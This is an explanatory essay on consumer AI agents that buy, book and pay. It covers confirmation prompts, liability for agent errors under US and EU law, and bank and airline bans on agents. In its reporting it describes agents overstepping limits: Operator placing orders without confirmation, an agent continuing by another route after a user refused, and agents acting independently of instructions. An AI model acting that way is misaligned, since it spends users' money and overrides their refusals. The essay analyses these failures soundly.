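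Good predictions of when an assistant will fail would also reduce the number of questions it needs to ask. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's.

### What assistants ask before they act

Assistants that buy things have usually been designed to ask for a final confirmation. OpenAI's Operator was supposed to ask before placing an order but didn't always. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that users were also frustrated when Operator chose between several valid options without consulting them. By the time a confirmation appears, the assistant may already have chosen the shop, the brand and the delivery time.

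Some developers are moving routine approvals from people to software. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace human approval of each action as the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, in which case Claude looks for another route. In the company's coding experiment, the check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that testers were shown. But a dental appointment booked for the wrong Thursday is harder to recognize as a mistake than a command that deletes a database, because it looks like any other booking. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

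An assistant can also defeat the purpose of a refusal by looking for another way to do the task. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach. If a user refuses to let an assistant pay a bill by card, the assistant should ask whether the user objects to the card or to the payment before it tries the bank account.

A clarifying question can prevent mistakes that an approval prompt would not. If the assistant asks "Pay $84.20 to the electricity company?", the payment sounds right to a user who has forgotten that their old apartment has an account with the same company. If it asks "Which apartment is this for?", the user supplies the missing fact and doesn't have to notice the problem unprompted.

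Agents sometimes ask a person before proceeding, but not consistently. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% to seek approval. The company cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

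An agent that doesn't ask can make inconsistent assumptions about the user. The agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested assumed that the user lived in Washington State when it looked up prices for a children's museum, but not when it looked up prices for the Seattle Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. Whether it made the assumption apparently depended on each website's layout, though the user could have quickly told it where they lived. An assistant would become tiresome if it asked about every such assumption, but it should ask about those that change the price or the date.

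### People behind the assistant

A company can also have its own staff take over when an assistant can't finish a task. Google did this with Duplex, a system it introduced in 2018 to call restaurants and hair salons. Duplex could signal a human operator when it recognized it couldn't complete a call. In 2019, Google told the New York Times that people started about 25% of calls and stepped in during about 15% of the rest. By those figures, a person was involved in roughly 36% of calls.

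Meta tried something similar with Muse in September 2026. Paul (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, that contractors were quietly placing some of the calls that employees had asked Muse to make. Some businesses had been unwilling to talk to a machine. One employee complained that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that the caller was AI.

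A Meta vice president wrote that some tests indicated human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, though she gave no exact figure for the AI. At those rates, 2% to 5% of calls would still fail.

Employees worried that the human contractors making the calls would see sensitive information, which would undercut Meta's promise that each user's agent runs in isolation. One employee, who had asked Muse to negotiate his internet bill, said the transcript showed the contractor had made a racist reference. The vice president conceded that Meta should have disclosed the human callers before the test began, and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now. A Meta spokesperson said that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that any public version would include proper disclosures.

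## Who pays for an assistant's mistakes, and who will deal with it?

When a wrong payment gets past both the software's checks and the person approving it, the loss falls on the user, the developer, the merchant or the bank. The agent itself can't bear it under existing US law, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out. Courts have decided very little about which of the four should pay, and PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) called the question "wide open".

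### When a company's own assistant is wrong

The law is clearest when a company's own assistant misinforms a customer, as Air Canada's chatbot did when it told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after traveling. The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). A customer making this claim has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

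Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 for the difference in fares, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

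By the same reasoning, a dental practice whose assistant quotes $60 for a check-up would have trouble charging $120 on the grounds that the software invented the lower price. But Business Law Today notes that *Moffatt* is not a court decision, and other judges don't have to follow it. The decision also does not settle whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers did not have to consider whether those terms would have protected it.

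### When a user's assistant buys the wrong thing

If the assistant works for the customer, the customer is more likely to bear the loss. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It allows software to form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed what the software did. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but requires the software's action to be "legally attributable" to the person it binds. The 1999 law's drafters regarded such software as a tool, and wrote that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

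Geoffrey Fowler, whose assistant bought eggs without his approval, therefore probably owed the shop the money. The shop had received an ordinary order and couldn't know he had only asked the assistant to find cheap eggs.

The 1999 law lets people undo some mistakes. If someone types 12 instead of 1 and the seller's software gives them no chance to correct it, they can cancel the order by reporting the error promptly and returning the goods unused. But this rule covers errors an individual makes when dealing with somebody else's software. If the user's own assistant enters 12, it is doubtful that the user has made an error. The rule also doesn't apply if the seller showed a confirmation page, even if the assistant clicked straight through it. Ordinary contract law may help when the seller should have noticed the mistake, as when a household orders 500 dozen eggs.

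These laws were written when "electronic agents" followed fixed rules. If a user asked an assistant only for a flight's cancellation terms and it cancelled the flight, the user could argue that the cancellation was not attributable to them. No US court appears to have ruled on that argument.

Paying by credit card protects users less than many of them probably expect. The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. But use is unauthorized only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A user who saved the card in the assistant will find that hard to show. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but in this case the seller delivered what the assistant ordered.

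Evidence is another difficulty, because a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). A signed payment mandate could show what was authorized, but it would help the shopper only if the purchase broke the mandate's limits. For now, the shop's ordinary returns policy is often the most useful protection.

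### When the money goes to the wrong party

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, cover payments from a bank account. If a thief uses a lost debit card, the customer loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the loss, and at most $500 if they tell it later. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank statement can lose the full amount of any transfers made after those 60 days.

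These limits don't apply to losses caused by someone the customer gave the card or login to. If a customer lends a friend a debit card to withdraw $20 and the friend withdraws $200, the customer bears the whole loss. The customer stays responsible until they tell the bank that the friend no longer has permission.

A bank would probably apply the same rule if a user gave an assistant their login and it sent $84.20 to a stranger. The user could reply that the exception covers only a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organization. Software is neither, but the company that runs the assistant is an organization. Whether the exception applies to an assistant also appears to be undecided. For now, a user who wants to stop an assistant from making payments should tell the bank as well as change the assistant's settings.

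The outcome may also depend on how a criminal gets the money. If a hacker steals the login from the assistant's developer and uses it, the transfer is unauthorized and the usual limits on the user's liability should apply. Under the regulation, a bank can't make customers bear more of the loss because they were careless. But if a criminal uses a fake electricity bill to trick the assistant into sending the money, the transfer came from software that had the user's permission, so the user may have to bear the full loss. The user could still demand the money back from the criminal if someone can find them.

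Banks have begun to address these questions in their contracts. Terms that Citi introduced in November 2026 treat anything an outside AI agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). 송 also reported that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens had changed their terms, and that Wells Fargo's changes would take effect on November 24.

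Such terms may add little to the existing exception when the agent itself makes a mistake. The part about hacking is more doubtful, because customers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. California is examining whether large banks are shifting these losses to customers unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

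### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect. Developers can't use their terms of service to exclude this liability.

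The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, which rules out most of the errors that worry users. A user whose assistant sends $84.20 to a stranger has no claim under the directive, but one whose assistant deletes the family photographs may have one. If the assistant pays the bill for the user's old apartment and the utility cuts off power at the new one, the user could try to claim for spoiled food, but would first have to persuade a court that such a misunderstanding made the product defective.

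No court has applied the new rules yet, and they take effect through each member state's national law. The European Commission also proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over carelessly built AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Users with purely financial losses therefore still rely mainly on national contract, negligence and payment law.

### How the allocation of losses affects prevention

Developers' terms of service usually leave most of the loss with the user. OpenAI's US terms in 2025, for example, offered its services "as is" and capped the company's liability at $100 or whatever the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. A subscriber paying $20 a month could have recovered at most $240, even for a $2,000 booking that nobody could cancel. Visa and Mastercard promise cardholders "zero liability", but like the legal protection, this covers only unauthorized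 transactions.

A developer could promise to cover customers' losses from its assistant's errors. Developers have accepted other kinds of liability when doing so helped them sell their products. In 2023, OpenAI promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its models' output and to pay the resulting costs.

Who bears the loss affects which safeguards a developer finds worth buying. The rule for when to ask a user can be adapted to show this. If the developer bears a share s of each loss, a safeguard saves it money only when

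s × p × d × L > c

Suppose an assistant gets one payment in 2,000 wrong, each error costs $40, and an extra check costs half a cent per payment and catches 80% of errors. The check prevents an average of 1.6 cents of losses per payment, so it is worthwhile overall. But a developer that pays for the check and bears only 20% of losses saves about a third of a cent per payment, which is less than the check costs, so it has no direct financial reason to add it. The developer would have to bear more than about 31% of losses for the check to save it money.

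Cash machines provide some evidence for this effect. The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that US banks had protected their machines well because they had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, where customers had to prove that the bank was at fault, banks became careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security. This comparison can't rule out other causes.

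Reputation also gives developers a reason to prevent errors, though a weaker one for errors that users never notice. If developers had to pay for every mistake, users would have less reason to set a spending limit or read a confirmation. A guarantee could partly avoid this by covering only errors the developer can control, such as a payment that differs from the bill, and only up to a limit the user has set.

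### Companies that refuse agents

A company that fears it will have to pay for an agent's mistakes can also refuse to deal with agents. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase began blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them, according to *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026). PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the largest US banks had adopted similar rules. Customers of these banks can still let some outside services view their accounts, but they can't have an outside assistant log in and send the $84.20. The assistant has to pay another way, such as with a card.

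Banks have some evidence that AI agents are unreliable. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) reports that sources at several banks said agents had acted independently of users' instructions. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America indicated its restrictions would last while it worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes. Albu also describes a commercial worry. Lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would benefit customers and cost banks money, but only if the agents worked well.

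United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for travelers on November 11, 2026, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026), the airline warned of unintended purchases, account changes and use of frequent-flyer miles, and noted that travelers themselves must confirm at check-in that their luggage contains no banned items. United can cancel a reservation that breaks the ban, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026), so a user could lose a ticket even if the assistant booked the right flight.

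The ban's wording goes well beyond these risks. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the new terms, which count software that searches for flights as an agent and apply even if the passenger approves every action. An approved booking carries much less risk of an unintended purchase, and the check-in rule has nothing to do with buying a ticket. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst quoted by Slashdot, suggested that United didn't want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers, or the cost of a surge in automated flight searches.

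Other airlines' choices also suggest that commercial interest matters. Cross reports that Delta has no arrangement for outside agents to book directly on its platforms, but offers its own assistant that can. Southwest lets ChatGPT users browse its flights, then sends them to its own website. Both airlines accept AI in some form but keep the final booking on their own systems.

Restaurants have a more practical complaint. An assistant can easily request or hold many tables, but a restaurant loses an evening's income from a table that stays empty after a late cancellation. One faulty assistant can cause many such problems, as Resy apparently found before it suspended an Instinct user's account. Automated reservations were already a nuisance before these assistants, because resellers used bots to grab popular tables. In 2024 New York passed a law that bars outside services from listing or selling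 tables without the restaurant's agreement. The law concerns resale, so it would not stop an assistant from booking a table for its own user.

### Why hardly anyone orders a ride through an agent

Some companies that provide everyday services get hardly any business from agents, so they have little to refuse. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*, collected figures from their autumn calls with investors. In the week of Halloween, agents booked four Uber rides and about 500 Uber Eats deliveries out of 320 million rides and deliveries, or about one in 635,000. DoorDash, another delivery company, had received perhaps several hundred orders from agents in total. Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, described the number from agents as "very non-material".

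These figures are early, since Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, two of the main consumer agents, launched only in September. They may also be too low, because an agent that clicks through a website in the customer's own browser can look like the customer, so a company may not count it.

Unreliability probably keeps some people from using agents. IT之家's *智能体叫车、点外卖"水土不服"，优步、DoorDash高管称没多少人用* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, mentions shoppers put off by ordering errors and by the fear that an agent would use their card without permission. But failed orders can't directly explain Uber's figures. Even if agents had failed at nine rides out of ten, people would have asked them for only about 40 that week, so most customers evidently never tried.

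Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had a simpler explanation. The median customer takes 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order a meal, so an agent can save almost no time, and a single confirmation question could use up most of what it saves.

Differences between kinds of shopping support this explanation. AI Founders' *AI agenti objednali za týden čtyři jízdy Uberem z 320 milionů* (2026) cites an October study in which agents completed 1.52% of US online orders, with groceries leading and expensive goods lagging. That share is nearly 10,000 times Uber's. The two figures may define an agent's order differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap is also too large for differences in reliability to explain. A weekly grocery order takes much longer than hailing a car, so people have more reason to delegate it.

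Chesky believes travelers prefer to choose for themselves, and said 80% of them like researching their trips. He has an interest in this explanation, because Airbnb plans to launch its own travel agent early next year. It is plausible for holidays, but not for chores such as paying an electricity bill, where few people enjoy making the choices.

Commercial interest explains the bans better than it explains the low numbers at Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb, which are developing their own AI tools but haven't shut out other companies' agents. The slow uptake for expensive goods is harder to interpret, because people may fear a costly mistake or may want to choose a $2,000 laptop themselves. A developer could test this by offering a refund guarantee to a random half of its users. If fear of errors is the main obstacle, those users should delegate expensive purchases much more often than the others.
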